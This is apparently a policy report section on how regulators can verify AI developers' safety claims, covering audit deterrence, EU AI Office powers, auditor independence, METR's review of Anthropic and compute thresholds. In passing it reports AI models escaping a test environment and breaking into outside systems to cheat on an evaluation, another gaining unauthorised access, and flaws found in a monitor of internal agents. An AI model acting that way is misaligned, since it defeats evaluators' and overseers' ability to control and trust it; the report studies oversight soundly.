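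The second stage is less convincing for very rare failures. In an earlier comparison on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. This does not show that the method is accurate for failure rates of one in a billion. The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl acknowledge is very conservative. In its standard form, excluding a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 samples, even if the average result is zero, compared with 299 for the simpler formula. Excluding a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18 samples.

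The method is also a poor fit for foundation models. When testers add random typing errors to a language model's input, the confidence scores often do not follow a normal distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds. The estimates may still be accurate. In one trial they were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. But the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, and people who want help with a weapon will use both, so a regulator could not use it to certify that a model will never help a terrorist. A regulator could use the method for narrower checks, such as whether a safety filter still works when users misspell words.

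### When random checks are enough

For most lower-tier developers, the regulator does not need to check every file. It only has to make cheating a bad bet. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic model in *Crime and Punishment*, in which a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected punishment. For an AI developer, cheating does not pay if:

chance of a check × chance that the check detects the breach × fine > gain from cheating

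Suppose the fine is €15 million and a developer would save €600,000 by inventing its test results. The saving is 4% of the fine, so to deter the developer, the chance of being checked multiplied by the chance that a check finds the false result must exceed 4%. An official who repeats two of six tests has a one in three chance of finding a single false result, so the regulator would have to check just over 12% of developers each year, or 25 out of 200. If better tools raised the chance of detection to 80%, it would need to check only 11.

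*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also finds that better detection is worth more than extra auditors. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control it inspects. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three yearly audits. The paper suggests automating checks and concentrating on the controls most likely to be faulty. The three-year figure is less relevant to AI, because a developer may have replaced the model by the second audit.

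Raising the fine takes no extra staff, but it stops adding deterrence once the fine exceeds what the developer can pay. A €15 million fine deters a company worth €3 million no more than a €3 million fine does, so the chance of being checked multiplied by the chance that a check detects the violation must still exceed 20%. If a check has a one in three chance of detecting it, the regulator would have to check over 60% of such companies.

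Deterrence also works only on developers that know they are breaking the rules. A developer that runs its tests badly but in good faith does not expect a fine, so raising the fine will not make its model safer.

#### Why deterrence fails for irreversible harm

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares making people pay for accidents afterwards with regulating their behaviour in advance. Two of the factors that favour regulation are that people may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause and that they may escape a lawsuit. Fines have the same two weaknesses, which are serious for a developer whose model could cause a disaster.

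Suppose the same false test result, which saves the developer €600,000, creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs €50 billion. The expected damage is €50 million. If the developer has a 4% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be €1.25 billion for the expected penalty to equal this damage, and most companies would go bankrupt long before paying it in full.

A smaller fine might still deter a developer that weighs the risks correctly. But some will underestimate the chance of detection, and others may be close to bankruptcy and have little to lose. If 5 developers in 100 cheat about the accuracy of a translation tool, the regulator can fine them and order corrections. But if even one developer cheats about a model that then helps someone start an epidemic, a fine can't undo the deaths or delete the copies of the model.

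Random checks are therefore enough when the harm is reversible, the developer can afford the fine, and the gain from cheating is small. When irreversible harm is plausible, the regulator should check every developer concerned before release.

### Four invented developers

The table shows how the procedure would work for four developers. All the details are invented.

| Developer | Start | Reasons to go up | Reasons to go down | Result |
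|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small modifier | Step 1 | Training data on hazardous chemicals | None | Step 2 for chemistry, step 1 for the rest |
| Open-weight developer just under the threshold | Step 2 | Irreversible release with fairly strong biology skills; a missed test | None | Step 4 for biology, before release |
| Widely used but less capable model | Step 1 | 40 million users; an incident | None | Step 3 for advice on benefits, step 2 for the rest |
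| Frontier company | Step 5 | Plans to automate its research | Recent inspection of its security | Step 6 for internal use, step 4 for security, step 5 for the rest |

#### The small modifier

The ten-person firm from the earlier example, which adapted an open model to answer questions about storing chemicals, would normally get only random checks. But because it trained the model on material about hazardous substances, an official reads the chemistry part of its file before the firm releases the model.

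The adapted model's refusal rate is two percentage points lower than the original's. If the firm tested each model on 100 requests, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The official cares more about whether the adapted model is better at chemistry than the original, which anyone can already download. Their chemistry scores are almost the same, so the official approves the file after half a day's work. The firm retrains its model every month, but the official will review the file again only if the refusal rate or chemistry score changes by more than an agreed amount.

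#### The open-weight developer

This company has 120 employees. It has trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 90% of the EU threshold, and plans to publish the weights. With its safeguards removed, the model solves 38 out of 100 laboratory problems, just below the warning level of 40. The company starts at step 2 because its model is so close to the EU threshold, and moves up to step 3 because nobody can recall the weights after release. Last year it also published a retrained version without repeating the required tests, which moves it up to step 4.

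The auditors test the model without its safeguards and fine-tune it on biology textbooks to see whether it exceeds the warning level. The regulator would normally want evidence that the model gives usable help with fewer than 0.1% of dangerous requests, which takes 2,995 tests in which the model gives no such help. If the regulator assumes that open release triples the expected harm, it should require a third of that rate, which takes 8,986 such tests.

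An AAL-1 audit is expensive for a company of this size, and the company could reasonably complain that an official would only repeat a few tests for a competitor with a clean record. The regulator can reduce the cost by limiting the audit to biology. The company could also offer the model through an API first and publish the weights later, when there is more evidence about how people use the model. If the company complies fully for two years, it will go back to step 3.

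#### The widely used model

This developer's assistant comes with a popular brand of phone and has 40 million monthly users in the EU. It is cheap to run and much less capable than the leading models. Vanschoren's first round of tests would probably exempt it from further testing, but a small fault could affect many people, so it goes up to step 2. After a recent update, the assistant gave wrong answers in one language about how to claim unemployment benefit. The developer reported this promptly, and an official now repeats the tests of its advice on benefits.

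If users ask two million questions about benefits each month, an error rate of 0.1% means 2,000 wrong answers. The model will almost certainly make some mistakes in testing, so the official estimates the error rate in each language instead of trying to get 2,995 answers without an error. Real questions, with personal details removed, make the best test. The check can happen after release because the developer can correct the model on its own servers and people who received wrong advice can usually still make a claim.

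#### The frontier company

This company released one of the world's most capable models two months ago, so it starts at step 5, which already accounts for severe misuse of its products. But it also plans to let its next model do most of the company's AI research with little supervision. A loss of control could be irreversible and could happen before any release, so the company's claims about internal use move up to step 6.

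A full AAL-3 audit is not yet feasible, so the regulator asks for the parts that are: auditors with the same access as employees, and continuous monitoring of the research agents. Until the auditors are satisfied, staff must approve every large training run that the model proposes. An independent team inspected how the company protects its model weights two months ago, and nothing relevant has changed since, so the new auditors only need to confirm that its findings still apply.

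Random checks would not work here, even for minor duties that affect the release date. If releasing a model a month early is worth €60 million to a company, a €15 million fine will not deter it, even if it is certain to be caught.

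## Who does the checking, and with what access and staff

The frontier company in the last example needs checkers who understand its research, have access inside the company and don't depend on it for money. A legislature can assign this work to a public regulator working from its own offices, private auditors accredited by the government, or government evaluators stationed inside the companies.

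The table gives a rough comparison. The last column is the least certain because the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside US companies, is still a draft.

| | Public regulator | Accredited private auditors | Government evaluators inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on law, but struggles to match industry pay | Strong in particular fields, though few firms cover them all | Learn how the company really works, but need the same scarce skills |
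| Independence | No financial tie to developers, but open to political pressure | Weak if the developer chooses and pays the auditor | No financial tie, but may grow close to the staff |
| Legal power | Can demand documents, order changes and impose fines | Only what a contract or statute gives them | The regulator's powers, used on the spot |
| Speed | Slow, because formal requests have deadlines and appeals | Can start quickly once both sides agree terms | Fast once in place, because they see decisions as they happen |

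### The EU's AI Office

The EU relies mainly on a public regulator. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report, lists its main powers by article of the AI Act:

- Documents (Article 91): the Office can require a provider to hand over technical documentation and other information.
- Evaluation (Article 92): it can evaluate a model and request the access it needs to do so.
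- Measures (Article 93): it can order a provider to correct a breach, and can have a model taken off the market.
- Fines (Article 101): it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. A provider can be fined just for refusing an information request, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Without that penalty, a provider with something to hide would risk little by ignoring the request.

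These powers allow the Office to check some providers more deeply than others. It can start with documents, then evaluate the model if important questions remain. The Act also lets it appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so it does not have to employ every specialist it needs.

It will probably need them, because the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

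The power to demand documents is of limited use if officials do not know what to ask for. The Office has therefore set up a complaint tool for the public, a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mätzler did not find the document simple, although it was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, such as evaluating the model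 and protecting it from attack.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 providers received requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, gives the same number and adds that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September. It reports that one set of questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models and the other concerned copyright and transparency. The second set went especially to providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office or had not published a summary of their training data.

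The Office thus graded its checks in practice, although the Act contains no scale of verification. It asked more of providers whose models could do the most damage, and apparently also of those with a poor record of cooperation. But even the longest questionnaire is a fairly light check, because someone still has to find out whether the provider's written answers are true.

In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report, the requests followed the Hugging Face break-in and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies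 had voluntarily supplied documents, which the Office judged insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

By late November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from The Future Society and other groups, who want the Office to go beyond questions and use evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. They point out that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

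### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice gives private evaluators a role by requiring outside tests of most top-tier models. Qualified evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security.

The exception for companies that find no qualified evaluator applies only if they start looking early. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. A company that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

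This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, since a law that required an impossible test would block every release. But the company writes the call for evaluators, sets the fee and decides who is qualified, so it could offer two weeks of black-box access on terms no serious evaluator would accept, then report that its search had failed.

The AI Office could make this harder by asking the developer for its call for evaluators, the replies and its reasons for each rejection. If an evaluator was willing to do the work on normal terms, the exception would not apply. If none was, the Office could send its own staff or an expert it had appointed to do the check instead.

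The Code also requires providers to assign responsibility for "risk assurance" within the company. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission department that includes the AI Office, treats this as one of four roles, alongside overseeing risk, owning it, and supporting and monitoring its management. The people in these roles answer to the provider, so their work does not count as verification in the sense used here. It can still save outside evaluators time, since well-kept internal test logs let them look for errors instead of reconstructing what the company did.

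### Finding and paying private auditors

A January 2026 estimate put the number of specialists able to do this work at only a few hundred. Their skills differ, so an expert in biological weapons may know little about protecting model weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms subcontract or form consortia to cover the gaps. They also propose an accreditation programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a small biology firm could qualify in that field alone.

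Meanwhile, demand for outside checks is growing. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, one of the signatories, already uses METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations. If a dozen companies each want three or four evaluators, the same few specialists will receive most of the requests.

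When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Without lying, it might stop testing a little early, accept a doubtful explanation or describe a serious weakness as an area for improvement. Companies can also shop around for an auditor known to be lenient.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between the industry and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies, could inspect the firms' work and withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that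 make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that developers pay audit fees into a fund run by the regulator, and that the fund pay the auditors. ARI would also cap the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from any one developer and require auditors to rotate between developers.

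The fund stops a developer from withholding an auditor's fee, but it does not by itself stop the developer from hiring a different auditor next time. The revenue limit helps, but it is hard to apply in a market with few customers. Suppose 12 developers are split evenly among six audit firms, with contracts of equal size. Each firm then gets half its revenue from each of its two clients. To lower that share to 25%, each firm would need four clients, so each developer would have to hire two auditors, which would double the demand for specialists. ARI recognises the difficulty and would adjust the limit to the size of the market.

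Rotation also has drawbacks. A new team needs time to learn how a company trains and tests its models, and in a field this small the replacement may have worked for the company before. It would make more sense to rotate the people in charge of the checking fairly often and the firm they work for less often.

### The argument for government examiners first

ARI argues that there is no healthy market for private verification yet, so a law should not depend on one. Its plan covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would begin with government examiners and bring in private ones later:

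1. The government carries out every examination.
2. For each type of risk, the government and one accredited private auditor both examine the developer, which chooses the auditor.
3. Two accredited auditors examine each type of risk. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

The private auditors would take on more work only in fields where the regulator had certified that enough auditors were available. The government would still do some examinations itself in every phase, to keep its staff in practice and give them results to compare with the auditors' findings. A marked difference between two examinations would trigger a review.

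In ARI's view, private auditors could help check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but only the government should judge whether the framework is good enough, because deciding how much safety is enough is a matter of public policy. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead let a licensed private organisation assess both the framework and its likely effects.

It would also link an auditor's legal liability to how much others rely on its work. New auditors could have some protection from lawsuits while the government also examined the same risks. They would lose most of that protection once their own examinations became the main check.

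Brundage and colleagues favour an industry of private auditors, partly because it would avoid relying entirely on government officials for technical expertise, capacity and agility. The EU's experience gives them some support, since a 36-person unit cannot examine dozens of providers in depth. ARI partly agrees. It thinks government can maintain deep expertise but probably cannot handle the volume of work as the number of developers and models grows.

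Officials also face political pressures that private auditors largely escape. A minister might want them to treat a national champion leniently, or a company that has criticised the government harshly. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. ARI proposes writing the criteria into the statute and involving the courts. For example, an emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

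On balance, ARI's sequence is safer. An agency that has never examined a frontier model will struggle to accredit auditors or notice when they do poor work. If it starts by doing its own examinations, it can hand over routine tasks later. The plan still needs a budget and salaries that attract specialists, and ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a US national laboratory. If the government cannot fill the posts, every developer could end up waiting for the same few examiners in the first phase.

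### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent evidence about working inside a company comes from METR, a private group. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

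METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

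In May, before it had this access, METR criticised the corresponding part of Anthropic's February risk report, partly because it relied on a small employee survey with poorly framed questions. METR could explain why the survey was weak evidence but had little other evidence to offer. By November, access to scores for unreleased models let it estimate the rate of progress itself.

This was much better than asking people how much faster they felt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

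The access also let METR compare two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

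According to Brinsa, METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly two than as less than two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An official with only the public report would have read that the figure was below two and had no reason to question it.

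#### Limits on the access

Even METR's team lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team had not asked to try those models and worked from records and interviews. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this and, as a voluntary evaluator, had no way to insist that the check continue.

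Another limit was that Anthropic redacted most of METR's strongest evidence. METR could disclose where the redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can follow the calculation based on benchmark scores but cannot check how METR weighed the other evidence.

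Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other laboratories. This is a serious reason, particularly if faster progress is itself the danger. However, Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and cannot develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Researchers need to see the evidence to find out which methods work.

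Giving a regulator the unredacted report would resolve part of the conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this in some cases, with a summary for the public. Officials could then check whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusion. Outside researchers still could not use that evidence to improve the methods, so the regulator might publish it once it had lost most of its commercial value.

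#### What one voluntary case can show

The assessment shows that a small team with internal data can, in eleven weeks, find important doubts that a company left out of its public report. Such doubts can matter even if nobody made up any figures. Anthropic's public and private reports differed mainly in how much doubt they expressed.

It does not show how often company reports mislead, or whether the same access would work at a company with something serious to hide. Such a company would be unlikely to invite METR in. Even if it did, it could narrow the questions, drop an awkward check as Anthropic did, or end the arrangement.

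Independence remains a concern even when evaluators are unpaid. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

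Before the assessment appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had. METR shares a research centre with some employees of AI laboratories, and Gyges doubts that it would meet the independence rules for accountants. Anthropic has compared METR to bank examiners, but their authority differs because a bank cannot make its examiners leave.

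METR's willingness to question the August report in public weakens the claim that it cannot be a meaningful check, but the objection about authority still stands. In another exercise, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this. A government evaluator with a legal right to return could rerun the tests.

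### Dividing the work

METR's study gives a rough idea of how many people deep checks would take. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, to examine one question at one company. In mid-2025, 12 developers had models above the EU's compute threshold. If the AI Office examined each of them once a year on the Code's four main dangers, it would need 48 studies of this size, or 1,320 person-weeks. At 44 working weeks a year, that would occupy 30 of the evaluation unit's 36 people.

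The estimate is crude. Some studies would be quicker, especially when repeated, while tests of biological or hacking skills might take far longer than an analysis of existing data. The number of developers above the threshold has probably grown. But the estimate suggests that the Office could carry out checks this deep at only a few companies, or on only one or two risks at each.

Under a sensible division of work, officials would read the files of ordinary developers and repeat selected tests. Accredited auditors would conduct audits lasting weeks or months, and officials would repeat a sample of their work. The government would station its own evaluators at the handful of companies whose internal research could itself cause irreversible harm, and would use its legal powers to bring in private specialists when it lacked a needed skill.

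The statute should entitle evaluators to see unredacted records, use unreleased models and speak to staff without a manager present. It should also forbid a company from cancelling a check once it has begun. Access alone won't make the checks good. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

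Every organisation that receives this access also becomes a target for thieves. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Each audit firm that a regulator accredits adds another place from which someone might steal a developer's secrets, so the regulator should test the firms' own security before sending them in and keep the most sensitive material on the developer's premises.

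## Keeping thresholds and checks up to date

EU negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. Two changes have since made it less accurate. Developers have trained much larger models, which is a reason to raise it, and they have learned to get more out of the same amount of compute, which is a reason to lower it.

### How a fixed threshold ages

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a threshold has to rise 64-fold in three years to stay at the same fraction of that compute. If developers also need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability, the threshold instead has to fall 27-fold over the same period to keep covering models with that capability.

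Current estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This is Ho's own view, not an official Epoch estimate.

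| Purpose of the threshold | Yearly rate | Change in three years | 10^25 FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the largest training runs | 4× (illustrative) | Up 64-fold | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Follow the largest training runs | 5× (Epoch AI) | Up 125-fold | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Catch a fixed capability | 2× (low end of Ho's range) | Down 8-fold | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| Catch a fixed capability | 3× (illustrative) | Down 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 |
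| Catch a fixed capability | 10× (Ho's best guess) | Down 1,000-fold | 10^22 |

With Epoch's growth rate and Ho's best guess, the two updated thresholds are 125,000 times apart, so no single number could serve both purposes.

The efficiency rate is much less certain than the growth rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each level of capability has fallen. Ho explains that developers often don't disclose their training compute, and that benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Some improvements also help large models more than small ones. In one comparison Ho cites, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older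 design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

A regulator that lowered its threshold at an average rate could therefore set it much too low. The last figure in the table, 10^22, is a tenth of the compute at which the EU normally treats a model as general-purpose.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is for. The EU puts a model in the top tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, so the EU's threshold should rise as those models advance. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, so its threshold should fall as developers need less compute to build a model that could cause that much harm. It need not fall as fast as efficiency improves, because defences improve too. For example, software companies may since have fixed the flaws that a model could have exploited two years ago.

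A regulator that relies on common tests to find dangerous models does not have to keep lowering its compute threshold, and can use the threshold just to find frontier models.

### Ways to update a threshold

#### Amendment by the regulator

A legislature can let the regulator change a threshold. The European Commission can do this through a delegated act, which amends non-essential parts of an EU law without a new law. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. Changing a threshold this way is much faster than passing a law, and the regulator can consider any relevant evidence. But the threshold stays the same if the regulator is busy or cannot decide.

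#### Automatic indexing

Indexing uses a formula in the law to update a threshold on a fixed date. US merger law, for example, requires companies to notify the government of deals above a certain size. That threshold began at $50 million and rises with the economy. In 2025 it was $126.4 million.

Compute is harder to index because training runs grow unevenly. The largest model of 2023 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In September 2026, the largest known run was still Grok 4, which used ten times as much compute. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year, it would have been more than 80 times as large as Gemini Ultra's by then. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 and rose at that rate would have passed Grok 4 by mid-2026, leaving no known model above it.

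Some developers may have kept larger runs secret, but the slowdown has other causes too. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training of a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Transformer also cites a chip shortage.

Growth in training compute may slow further. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Around 2027 they will reach nine months, and extending them further makes little economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, although developers could compensate by using more chips.

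#### A relative threshold

A relative threshold covers any model within a set distance of the largest or most capable one. The EU defines high-impact capabilities in a similar but looser way, by comparing a model with the most advanced ones.

Setting the threshold relative to the largest training run could keep the regulator's workload steadier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028 that use more than one-tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Its median forecast for the total number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 165 by the end of 2028. The workload could still vary under the relative threshold, because the 90% interval is 6 to 35 models a year. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 also vary widely, from 3 to 56 models near the largest run.

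A single developer can also move the threshold for everyone else. When xAI released Grok-3, trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run would have jumped to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25, would have dropped out of the top tier. Developers cannot predict such jumps because they don't know how much compute their competitors will use.

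#### Capability triggers

Under a capability trigger, a model gets deeper checks when it reaches a certain score on a test of a dangerous skill. SB 53 requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their frameworks. A capability trigger works even if the developer used little compute. But tests become too easy or leak into training data, and they can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

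In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer compute as the main trigger because of the second problem. They want governments to be able to halt the largest training runs worldwide, and would keep the compute limit current with a broad set of capability tests, which they do not specify. If a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed, an expert panel could lower the limit. For example, if a score that used to take 10^25 FLOP now took 4 × 10^24, the limit might fall to 4 × 10^24 or, with a safety margin, 2 × 10^24.

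#### Scheduled review

A scheduled review requires someone to reconsider a threshold by a set date. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department has to keep those definitions focused on models at the frontier, which suggests a higher threshold, even though the law's definition of catastrophic risk suggests a lower one. The legislature can ignore the department's recommendations.

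#### A default that the regulator can override

Indexing and review work better together. Each year, the regulator could calculate a new threshold from the compute figures in developers' files and publish it with the method. The new number would take effect unless the regulator gave reasons for choosing another. The threshold would then change without further action, but the regulator could still intervene if an unusual training run had skewed the result.

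### The moving target problem

Under a relative threshold, a model can leave the top tier within months without becoming any safer, because newer models overtake it. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a law that covered every model within 7 points of the best would cover about six months of progress. GPT-5 set a record of 150 points in August 2025. Under such a law, it would have left the top tier on 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55.

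Regulators have good reasons to check older models less. Once many models have the same dangerous skill, a thorough audit of one of them does little to keep that skill from people who want to misuse it. Auditors are also scarce, and new models are more likely to have undiscovered capabilities.

But an older model can become more dangerous as it becomes cheaper and more people use it. Openly released models are a particular concern because nobody can recall them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. If the law's top tier covered only models less than six months behind the frontier, an open model could acquire serious hacking skills without ever entering it.

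*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* raises a related objection to EU law, finding no clear reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false information should count as a systemic risk only when it comes from the most advanced models.

Raising a fixed threshold causes the same problem, because every model between the old number and the new one leaves the top tier on the same day. A regulator can avoid this by setting different rules for entering and leaving. A model could enter because it was close to the frontier, but leave only if it scored low on tests of specific dangers or added little to what people could already do with free models. Auditors could also start checking some claims less deeply sooner than others. After a year, they might stop searching a model for unknown capabilities but continue to test its safeguards.

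### The EU's review of its threshold

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. This is formally an obligation, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary and has no deadline. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which may be a reason to lower a compute threshold, while better hardware makes larger training runs affordable, which may be a reason to raise it.

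Governments began to press for a change before the rules applied. In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold and the related criteria by 2 August that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, Germany was also pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for providers to contest their classification. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

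The Commission knew that the threshold was becoming outdated in two ways. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that large numbers of models had probably crossed it, and that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models above it but would not capture frontier models trained with less compute. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned in November that compute might quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

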